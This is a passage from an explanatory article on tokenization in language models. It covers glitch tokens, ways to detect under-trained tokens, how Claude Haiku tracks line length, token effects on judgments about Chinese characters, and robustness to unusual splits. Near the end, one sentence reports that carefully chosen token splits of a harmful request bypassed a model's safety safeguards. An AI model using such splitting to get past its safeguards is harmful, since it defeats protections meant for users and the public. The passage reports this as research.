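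The tokenizer still affected the design. Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, and the calculator worked poorly when Dietz and Klakow lined up its digits from the right, as people do on paper. Lining them up from the left solved the problem.

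## Glitch tokens: strings a model cannot repeat

In January 2023, ChatGPT could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". When users asked it to, it answered "distribute". The string, with a space before it, was a single token in the model's vocabulary.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe how they found glitch tokens by accident. They had sorted the embeddings of all the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary into clusters and were looking up the token nearest the center of each one. They expected a typical member, such as a common first name in a cluster of names, but they kept getting the same few strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which had nothing to do with the clusters. Many of these strings had embeddings close to the average of all the embeddings. A web search didn't explain the strings,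 so the researchers asked ChatGPT.

To find more, they asked a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions to repeat every token in the vocabulary. A few thousand replies looked wrong. They then gave the tokens that had produced those replies to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed the set to 374. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused". Many were pieces of longer words, and ChatGPT completed them, turning "bsite" into "website" and "ysics" into "physics".

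The other 133 produced much stranger replies. GPT-3 sometimes replied that it couldn't hear the user, or that the user lacked permission. It repeated "DevOnline" as "dog", answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and responded to "petertodd" by spelling, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. When asked to repeat one of these tokens, it sometimes produced a different one that it could not repeat when asked directly.

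The replies also varied, even though the researchers had set GPT-3 to always choose the most probable next token. "guiActiveUn" led to "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". The researchers guess that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determined which one GPT-3 chose.

The strings look odd, but models can repeat odd strings. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins showed three smaller models some examples of copying and then gave them a new string to copy:

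| Copied correctly | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 anomalous tokens | 21% | 51% | 20% |
| 100 English words | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| 100 nonsense strings | 89% | 94% | 100% |

A tokenizer usually splits a nonsense string into short, common pieces, which the model can copy one at a time. But "SolidGoldMagikarp" reaches the model as a single number that hardly ever appeared in its training data.

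### Where the strings came from

SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and davidjl123 are the usernames of people who took part in r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upward by posting one number after another. The token "davidjl" comes from davidjl123, who had posted there 163,477 times, according to Willison (2023).

Other tokens come from the logs of computer games such as Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program, or from the code of online shops ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline"). Several come from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game, including one for the Japanese rendering of "thirty-one", apparently because Baskin-Robbins, an ice cream chain that advertises 31 flavors, once had its own dungeon in the game.

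All of these strings are very common in a few places and rare everywhere else. A tokenizer's vocabulary depends on how often a string occurs, even if it occurs in only a few documents. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, could check this for StarCoder2, a programming model, because its developers published the text used to train its tokenizer. Several long tokens came from one document that repeated a long run of placeholder Latin without spaces. Several others, including "Ostschwizertütsch", which refers to a Swiss German dialect, came from a single list of word-game solutions.

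### How a token goes untrained

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often use different text for each. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that OpenAI made GPT's vocabulary from a broad collection of web pages but trained the models on a more carefully selected one. If the selection left out the counting threads and shop code, their tokens would have stayed in the vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in training.

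Byte-pair encoding can leave unused tokens even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. In the toy vocabulary built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", the tokenizer had to create "new" before it could build "newest". But "new" always merges with the ending that follows it, so a model trained on those four words would never receive "new" as a token. After all ten merges, the corpus uses only nine of the 21 symbols in the vocabulary. In a real vocabulary, most short pieces also appear in other words, but some long ones don't. For example, "TheNitrome" is left over from building "TheNitromeFan", and "GoldMagikarp" from building "SolidGoldMagikarp".

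In most models, the input embedding table is separate from the numbers that the final layer uses to score possible next tokens, so training adjusts a token's embedding only when the token appears in the input. If a token never appears, its embedding keeps its random starting values, or shrinks toward zero if the developers use weight decay, which reduces the size of a model's numbers slightly at each step.

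Training affects unused tokens differently in the final layer. At every step, it raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the others. A token that never comes next only has its score lowered, so the model learns to give it a probability close to zero in any context. Even if the model could tell from its input which token to copy, the final layer would still make that token very unlikely.

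GPT-2 uses a single embedding table for input and output, so training moves its unused embeddings away from their starting values in roughly the same direction. This may be why Rumbelow and Watkins found so many of them together. Distance from the average embedding doesn't reliably identify glitch tokens, though. In GPT-J, which has separate tables, the anomalous tokens closest to the average were about 0.06 away from it, compared with a mean distance of 1.00 for all tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the anomalous tokens were among the farthest from the average.

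When someone types one of these strings, the model looks up an embedding that contains little or no information about the string's letters or meaning, so it has to guess from the rest of the prompt. The model has had almost no opportunity to learn how these strings are spelled, whereas it may have learned the spelling of "strawberry" and still fail to use it.

### Detecting under-trained tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins found their tokens by watching for strange replies. Land and Bartolo instead looked for tokens whose embeddings suggested that they had rarely or never appeared in training. They call these under-trained tokens.

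For a model with separate tables, they measure the length of each token's input embedding *e*:

‖*e*‖ = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²)

A length near zero suggests that weight decay has shrunk the embedding without any training to counteract it. For a model with a shared table, they first average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders that the developers reserved for later. They call this average *u* and calculate how far each embedding's direction differs from it:

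1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

The result is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Land and Bartolo then take the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores and test them on the model with three prompts. One prompt shows the token being copied many times and asks for it again, which makes an ordinary token almost certain to come next. If the token's probability stays below 1% on all three, they count it as confirmed. They leave out tokens that contain only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text.

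| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

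Usually, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary failed the test. These counts are conservative because a token can pass such a repetitive test and still cause errors in ordinary conversation.

For OLMo, Land and Bartolo could compare the embeddings with the training text. The less often a token occurred there, the more suspicious its embedding looked, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. They also ran the prompts on nearly all of OLMo's tokens and confirmed 191 as glitch tokens. They had already found more than nine in ten of these by testing only the most suspicious 2%.

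Two comparisons in the table also fit the idea that under-trained tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to build a tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use nearly the same tokenizer, which was built from the Pile. GPT-NeoX was also trained on the Pile and had 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo was trained on a different collection of text and had 178. Similarly, "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed token for GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, but not for GPT-2 itself. The models in each comparison also differ in other ways.

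The method needs access to the embeddings, which most commercial models don't provide. To test those models, Land and Bartolo put suspicious strings into a list of made-up passwords and asked the model to copy the list exactly. Every OpenAI model they tried that was older than GPT-4o failed on many of the strings, and Claude 2.1 failed on some. The strings they had for Claude had no effect on Claude 3, which seems to use a different tokenizer.

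### Tokens that a model half knows

OpenAI had apparently fixed the original problem in ChatGPT by February 14, 2023, but other models still had trouble with such strings. In June 2023, Willison collected examples of GPT-4 reading "davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Two of the three contain the j, d and l of the original, so GPT-4 seems to have picked up some of its letters.

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) found many cases of partial knowledge in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It tested 70,698 of about 128,000 tokens, leaving out Chinese tokens and others with unusual characters, and used two slightly different prompts to ask V3 to repeat each one. R1, which is based on V3, had trouble with the same tokens.

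Many glitch tokens were fragments of longer words. When asked to repeat "CHANTABILITY", DeepSeek-V3 produced "MERCHANTABILITY", a word that appears in capitals in software licenses. As with "bsite", the model associated the fragment with the longer word but did not produce the fragment alone.

Many of the other glitch tokens came from Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. "Kasarangang" means "moderate", and DeepSeek sometimes repeated it as "temperature" or "°C". Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word when describing temperatures, so the model had probably learned something about its context. The model also tended to produce words starting with k for this token, and words starting with a, such as "angle", for the related token "asarangang". Hiraoka and Inui's probes also recovered the first letter from an embedding more easily than any other letter.

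Other tokens seemed to carry almost no information, and DeepSeek filled them in from the surrounding words. When asked to repeat "Nameeee", it treated the token as an emoji or symbol. But the question "Who is John Nameeee?" produced John McCain and John the Baptist, and "What's Nameeee plus Nameeee?" produced "one plus one". R1 occasionally treated the token as the marker that ends its reasoning and stopped partway through.

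These examples come from about a day of informal experiments, so they don't indicate how common each type is. The search also missed some tokens because, as a commenter pointed out, it put every string in quotation marks. "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is one token by itself but splits into several after a quotation mark. The quotation mark has the opposite effect on "riedenheit". Anyone testing for glitch tokens has to check which tokens the tokenizer produces from the prompt.

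### Finding GPT-5's glitch tokens through another model

GPT-5's embeddings are not public, but OpenAI published those of gpt-oss, a pair of open models, in August 2025. OpenAI says the gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Finke (2025) reports in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* that GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary. Finke therefore looked for suspicious tokens in gpt-oss and tried them on GPT-5.

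One was "ауааԥсыра", the word for "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat it, and the model answered with a word that means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. GPT-5 seems to have learned roughly what the token means without learning how to write it, but the evidence is a single reply.

The embeddings did not look as Land and Bartolo's method would predict. About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, and Finke thinks these probably never occurred in training. But many of the strange tokens had very long embeddings, nearly as long as those of "accordingly" and "code". These included pieces of Abkhaz and Armenian, and Chinese advertising phrases for lotteries and adult websites. Finke doesn't have an explanation for this, and a commenter warned that an embedding's length depends on many things besides how often the token occurred.

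Finke then took 50 Chinese tokens with long embeddings and asked several models to translate each one and name its language, four times per token. GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4 got them all right, so the phrases weren't too obscure to translate. Finke argues that the tokens GPT-5 recognized must have appeared at least a few times in its training data, perhaps in lists of banned phrases on the code-sharing site GitHub.

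### A much broader definition

Land and Bartolo usually counted less than 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) classed 12% to 20% of the vocabularies of ten open models as glitch tokens. The figures differ mostly because the two papers counted different things.

Tang and colleagues asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it out, and count its characters. They called a token a glitch token if the model failed any of these tests, however often the token had occurred in training. This definition includes the failures Land and Bartolo were looking for, but also ordinary spelling and counting mistakes. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

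Over the ten models, only 55% of the glitch tokens failed the repetition test. Another 23% passed it but failed on spelling, and 22% failed only on length. The two Llama models help to separate these groups, because they have the same vocabulary but differ in size:

| Tokens that failed | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% |
| Spelling but not repetition | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% |
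| Length only | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% |
| Total | 22,026 | 15,878 | −28% |

The larger model made less than half as many length-only errors but nearly as many repetition errors. If all these tokens had been very rare in the training data, the three groups would probably have shrunk by more similar amounts. Many of the length errors were probably ordinary miscounts.

Tang and colleagues argue that the length failures depend mostly on the particular token, because the models gave the right length for at least 80% of each vocabulary. But a model can count short tokens correctly and miscount long ones even if none of them are under-trained. Tang and colleagues also repeated their analysis using only the tokens that failed repetition, which make up a smaller share of each vocabulary, between 7% and 10%.

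This is still many times Land and Bartolo's figure. Tang and colleagues asked once and required an exact copy, so a model that turned "bsite" into "website" would fail. The repetition failures they counted therefore probably include many tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins would have called merely confused. Land and Bartolo's prompts show such fragments repeatedly, which makes them easy to copy.

### Sending the same string as other tokens

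The study aimed to repair these tokens without changing the model. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token. Other tokens can spell the same string, and the model may handle it correctly if it is split into those tokens instead.

Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge that produces each glitch token. This repaired 37% of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also damaged longer tokens. The tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so without that merge the word broke into three pieces and the model failed on it. In both models, the share of the vocabulary that failed the tests went up.

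GlitchPatch changes the tokenizer's output without changing the tokenizer itself. For each glitch token, a program ranks possible replacements made only of tokens that passed all three tests. It tries the top eight on the model, keeps one only if it passes further checks, and stores the results in a table. When a glitch token later appears in a prompt, the program replaces its number with the numbers of the chosen pieces and leaves every other token unchanged.

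This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average, ranging from 80.5% to 91% across models. Among tokens that had failed the repetition test, the average was 82%, so the result doesn't depend on easy corrections to spelling and length. The share of the vocabulary that failed fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no replacement, mostly because they were single bytes or already very short.

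Showing the model every letter or byte separately worked much less well. In the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it, this repaired only 48% to 54% of glitch tokens, even with no limit on the number of pieces. The best replacement was usually a few larger pieces that the model handled well, and it differed from token to token. (Models can often cope with unusual ways of splitting a text, but not equally well with all of them.)

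A successful repair doesn't prove that the original token was under-trained. Smaller pieces reveal more about a string's spelling and length, so they could also help with a token that is common but hard to spell. Trying eight replacements also gives each token several chances to pass, although the final tests were worded differently from those used to choose the replacement.

The improvement was smaller on tasks that were not used to choose the replacements. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five of the models. They asked about something whose name contained the token, had the model copy a sentence containing it, and used it as a name in code. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. The effect would be smaller still in everyday use, because most prompts don't contain these tokens. On four standard tests of knowledge, math and programming, only 1.9% of the questions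 did.

### A glitch made of ordinary words

Tang and colleagues say that glitch tokens still affect recent commercial models, and give Claude Opus 5 as an example. Their source, a forum post titled *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), describes a different problem.

Hruss found that typing "see the below", followed by a dash on a new line, made Claude produce what looked like somebody else's prompt. Hruss came to think that Claude was continuing an unfinished message, as a base model does, and not leaking other users' messages, as it first seemed. A base model has learned only to continue text and has not yet been trained to answer as an assistant. "See the math proof below" led Claude to write a proof, and "see the story below" led to a story. When Hruss asked where the text had come from, Claude said the user had written it.

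The phrase consists of some of the most common words in English, so its tokens can't be under-trained. Claude also had no trouble repeating, spelling or measuring them. It was mistaken about who had written what, which one commenter called a problem of role perception. The effect depended on the exact dash, the settings and apparently the user's account. One person reproduced it about 70% of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through the company's developer interface.

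The dash could in principle have an unusual role of its own. Another commenter compared it to a character that had once made ChatGPT produce text resembling its training data, perhaps because that character had separated training documents. But such a character would have appeared very often in training, unlike "SolidGoldMagikarp", which appeared very rarely.

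## Line length and Chinese characters: what models infer from tokens

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict where each line ends, although its tokens don't show how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

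The main example is a passage whose lines are limited to 50 characters, which the model has to work out from the earlier lines. The last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model writes it on the same line.

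The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku usually predicted the line breaks correctly by the third line.

### Adding up token lengths

Embeddings contain information about how long tokens are. Averaging the embeddings of all tokens of each length, from one to 14 characters, produced points that lay roughly around a circle.

The model adds up these lengths with attention heads, separate attention operations that run side by side in each layer. In the first layer, each head roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last newline, the character that ends a line. One head attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line. Tokens average about four characters, so its output during this stretch indicates about 16 characters. Later in the line, its attention spreads over the last four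 to eight tokens, and its output indicates a higher count, adjusted for whether those tokens are longer or shorter than average.

Other heads switch at different points in the line, and the sum of the heads' outputs is more accurate than any single head's output. Five heads in the first layer together predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97.

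To see how the model stores the total, the researchers averaged its internal states at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. The averages formed a continuous twisting curve, somewhat like the helix that models use for numbers, with each position along the curve representing a count.

The model uses this curve. Removing the six dimensions made its predictions much worse where a newline came next and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the state for 42 characters with the average state for a different count changed whether the model ended the line. But the count is approximate, and probes that read it from the second layer were typically off by about five characters.

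### Comparing the count with the width

The newline token at the end of each earlier line holds a similar count for the whole line, which gives the model a rough measure of the text's width. Some attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare this width with the current count by rotating one curve relative to the other.

A simplified version with a single circle shows how this works. Suppose the model represents the count *i* and the width *k* by the angles 2π*i*/*T* and 2π*k*/*T*, where *T* is larger than any width. If a head rotates the count forward by *d* characters, the match between the two is

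cos( 2π(*k* − *i* − *d*) / *T* )

The head's response is greatest when *k* − *i* = *d*, so that *d* characters remain. A head with *d* = 8 would respond most strongly at 42 characters in a 50-character line and at 92 in a 100-character line. If the model stored each count as a point on a straight line, multiplying the count by the width would give a number that kept growing, with no peak near the end of the line of text.

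The real curve has more dimensions than a circle, which makes neighboring counts easier to tell apart. In one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues found that the rotation raised the best match between counts and widths from about 0.25 to almost 1, the maximum. One head alone would still be unable to distinguish some distances, such as 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines the output of several heads with different offsets to tell them apart.

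The model also needs the length of the next word, which it hasn't written yet. In the example, features for "aluminum" are already active before the line break, much as features for "rabbit" were active before Haiku wrote its line of verse. In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. When the researchers applied such a boundary to real text, 91% of the time it gave a higher score to a place where the line ended than to a place where it continued.

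The explanation is incomplete because Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles a next word made up of several tokens.

Line breaking is easier than counting letters in some ways. The model needs only the length of each token, and an error of a character or two often makes no difference. Wrapped text is also common in training data, and each line break is evidence about the lengths of the tokens before it.

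### Place cells and illusions

The researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular place. Other features in Haiku respond to the distance from the end of the line, like the boundary cells that fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, just as animals' sense of number becomes less precise for larger numbers.

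Some of this structure may simply be an efficient way to store a quantity. The researchers simulated points on a sphere, with each point attracting its neighbors and repelling the rest. The points settled into a similar rippling curve, though the simulation did not involve text or brains.

The researchers also found that the string "@@" can disrupt the count. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one will attend to "@@" instead. This string appears in git diffs, which list changes to a program's code, and there it can make sense to start counting from "@@". When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum passage without changing the line's length, it drew the heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction.

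They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. The model had originally given the newline a probability of 79%. Most strings changed that probability moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely prediction. A few, mostly strings found in code such as ">>", "}}" and "||", had a much larger effect. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to affect the prediction more, which supports the researchers' explanation. But they tested all 180 strings on one passage, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in practice.

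The string "@@" also affected the model's answers to direct questions about which of two lines was shorter. The model answered as if the line began after the "@@". Gurnee and colleagues compare this to optical illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. In both cases a cue that is usually helpful may lead to a mistake, though they don't claim the two effects work the same way.

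### Line length in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), the technology company T-Tech looked for the same count in models that anyone can download. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted a newline where a line ended. Even a model that counts perfectly would make some errors here, because it can guess the next word wrongly. T-Tech also trained probes to read the character count from each layer:

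| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer for the probe | R² at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (all sizes tested) | 18 | 0.491 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes tested) | 6 | 0.363 |

Most of the models had learned to break lines, and their counts formed similar curves. GPT-2 was the exception. Even its largest version, several times the size of Pythia 410M, predicted only 19.7% of the newlines. T-Tech suggests that the difference comes from how much wrapped text was in the models' training data.

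Three dimensions captured most of the curve in the stronger models, compared with six in Haiku. The count was also easiest to read in later layers than in Haiku, and never in the first two.

That doesn't necessarily mean that these models count later than Haiku does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) also found a clear curve in Gemma 3 4B only around layers 18 to 22, but the dimensions that hold the count affected line breaking more in the first few layers. The probe scores also predict performance poorly. Pythia 160M scored slightly higher than Pythia 410M but predicted far fewer newlines, and Gemma 3 did well at line breaking despite its low score.

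T-Tech did not test whether the models use the count, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing the three main dimensions of the model's curve greatly increased its line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then fine-tuned the model to make its internal count follow a perfect helix, without training it on line breaks directly. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. Copying the improved helix into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something else.

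Models use a similar method to judge other lengths. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) identifies three attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B that compare the current position with a target length. In one experiment, a prompt contained random strings of equal length, and the model had to predict where the next one would end. When the researchers replaced the internal states at the ends of the earlier strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. The same heads were active near the ends of DNA sequences, tweets quoted in news articles and cells in text tables, although the researchers did not test whether the model depends on these heads in each case.

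### Chinese characters that share a token

People can see the length of a line, while a model has to infer it. Tokens can also contain patterns that people don't see, and these can influence a model's judgments. *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) reports an example in Chinese.

Most Chinese characters contain a semantic radical, a component that often hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" and "stem", for instance, both contain the radical for "grass". A computer typically stores a Chinese character as three bytes. Unicode arranges the characters by radical, so those with the same radical often begin with the same two bytes. If a tokenizer has no single token for a character, it splits the bytes into two or three tokens, and the first token can be a clue to the radical.

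The clue is sometimes wrong, as with some of these characters in GPT-4o's tokenizer (the bytes are in hexadecimal notation):

| Character | Meaning | Radical | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 骆 | camel | horse | E9 AA 86 | 10151, 228 |
| 骐 | spotted horse | horse | E9 AA 90 | 10151, 238 |
| 骶 | tailbone | bone | E9 AA B6 | 10151, 114 |
| 驸 | extra horse | horse | E9 A9 B8 | 9722, 116 |
| 隼 | falcon | bird | E9 9A BC | 11676, 120 |

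The first two bytes are the same within each block of 64 consecutive characters. The characters with the horse radical continue past the end of one block into the next, and those with the bone radical begin partway through that next block. The character for "camel" therefore shares its first token with the one for "tailbone" but not with the one for "extra horse".

Haslett tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. He paired each test character with four others of roughly similar frequency. One shared both its radical and its first token, one shared only the radical, one shared only the first token, and one shared neither. This gave 5,144 pairs for GPT-4, 520 for GPT-4o and 816 for Llama.

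The models had to say whether the two characters had the same radical and, separately, rate how similar their meanings were from 1 to 5. In a third test, they had to pick the odd one out of five characters. Four of these shared a radical and a first token, and Haslett varied the fifth. The table shows the effect of sharing a first token, after accounting for shared radicals and for how similarly people use the characters in ordinary text:

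| Effect of sharing the first token | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering that the radical is the same (percentage points) | +22.4 | +54.2 | +43.4 |
| Similarity of meaning (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.59 | +0.26 | +0.74 |
| Picking the fifth character as the odd one out (percentage points) | −29.4 | −45.5 | −42.5 |

GPT-4o and Llama were more likely to report a shared radical for pairs like "camel" and "tailbone", which share only a token, than for pairs like "camel" and "extra horse", which share only a radical. These two models have single tokens for many common characters, so they mostly split rare ones. They may rely more on the first token because they have learned less about these rare characters.

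The similarity ratings are the most direct evidence that tokens affect judgments of meaning, because the question that asked for them didn't mention radicals. The effect was moderate. For GPT-4o, sharing a token raised the rating about half as much as sharing a radical, which raised it by 0.55.

### Single-token characters and European suffixes

A larger vocabulary would give more characters a single token, which would remove the helpful clues along with the misleading one. GPT-4 recognized that two characters had the same radical 98.6% of the time when each was split into three single-byte tokens, but only 21.9% of the time when each was a single token. For GPT-4o the figures were 99.9% and 43.2%, though the first figure comes from only 17 pairs.

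This comparison probably overstates the benefit of smaller tokens. Nearly all the split characters with the same radical also began with the same byte. Haslett paired characters with different radicals at random, so they would usually differ in their first two bytes. A model could therefore do very well just by checking whether the tokens matched. That strategy would give the wrong answer on harder pairs like "camel" and "tailbone".

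Haslett found a similar but weaker effect in 12 European languages. In one English example, "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping" all end in the token "ing" for GPT-4, but "whimpering" ends in "pering". All five words have the same suffix, so it gives no reason to pick any of them as the odd one out. When the fifth word ended in the same token as the others, the models picked it about 20% of the time, as expected by chance. When it ended in a different token, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it 34% of the time and Llama 26%. When it had a different suffix, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it more than 90% of the time and Llama about 60%.

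The effect of tokens was statistically significant in English for all three models, but not in every language. Haslett presented words and characters in isolation and expects the effect to be weaker in full sentences, where context gives more information about meaning.

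## What happens when the encoding is changed

If tokenization causes a failure, changing the tokenization should remove it. Researchers can do this without altering the model, by splitting its input differently. They can also train the model further on text split in many ways, or build a model that reads bytes and has no fixed vocabulary. Larger changes may fix more failures, but they make it harder to tell whether the encoding made the difference, because a retrained model has also learned other things.

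### Splitting the input differently

A tokenizer always splits a string the same way, but other tokens in its vocabulary can usually spell it too. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 benchmarks to three models, splitting the text in ways that the models had not encountered in training. One version chose at random among all the splits finer than the usual one. Another gave every character its own token. The table shows how much of its ordinary score each model kept, on average:

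| Score kept | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models understood the text, because a model that understands nothing can still score by guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, OLMo 2 fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when every character was a token. That counts as keeping 42% of its score, but guessing among four options would itself score about 25%. Even so, Qwen2.5 clearly understood most of what it read.

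The models acquire this tolerance during instruction tuning, when developers train them on requests paired with good replies. Before that stage, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 responded to character-level input with garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Even then, they seemed to recognize the words. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat unusually split words, it succeeded about nine times in ten both before and after tuning.

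But the model couldn't reliably tell an unusual split from a spelling mistake. Given a misspelled word and a correct word split in an unusual way, it picked out the misspelling 48% of the time before tuning and 56% after, where guessing would give 50%. This confusion makes sense because odd splits in ordinary text mostly come from typos, such as "dicionary". Zheng and colleagues suggest that an untuned model continues the text in the same style, including its mistakes, while a tuned model has learned to reply fluently however the request is written.

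Zheng and colleagues then looked for tasks where a different split would help. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one token per character in the first three tasks below, and grouped digits in threes from the right in the last:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary split | Changed split |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Write words whose initials spell an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6 | 82.9 |
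| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The clearest result is in arithmetic, where grouping digits from the right improved performance. Llama's tokenizer splits 8492079913 into 849, 207, 991 and 3, while the changed version splits it into 8, 492, 079 and 913. The text, model and number of tokens were the same, so only the grouping can explain the improvement. Commas had a similar effect on GPT-3.5, but they also added characters to the input.

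The other gains are harder to interpret. Single letters rarely matter for describing what a program does, yet the model improved more on that task than on counting letters. Splitting the input into characters also gives the model many more positions to compute over, which may have helped. On CUTE, a set of questions about spelling, deleting and swapping letters or words, the same Llama model's score fell from 68.0% to 52.7% when it received separate characters. Six of CUTE's 14 kinds of question concern whole words, and the unusual split may have made those harder. Xu and Ma saw no improvement in counting when they forced one-letter tokens. Separate letters may help a model count, but the benefit is small and doesn't appear in every test.

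### Less tolerance outside English

All of these tests were in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests on six tasks in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its score on average, about twice its loss on Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks, though the tasks were different. Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. With one token per character, Llama lost 41.0%.

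Longer input doesn't explain most of this loss. When Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task using only unusual splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the ordinary split, most of the loss remained. Languages that the tokenizer normally breaks into more pieces tended to lose more, but Ghosh and Jyothi could not separate this from other differences, such as how much training text each language had.

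Their averages also leave out some of the languages that tokenizers handle worst. Qwen's tokenizer already splits Tamil, Bengali and several others into nearly single characters, so there were hardly any other splits to test.

Larger models lost slightly less. On a question-answering test, the loss fell from 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

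Unusual splits can also make a model's safety training less effective. Ghosh and Jyothi cite experiments by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) in which carefully chosen splits of a harmful request bypassed a model's safeguards without changing the text.

### Training on varied splits

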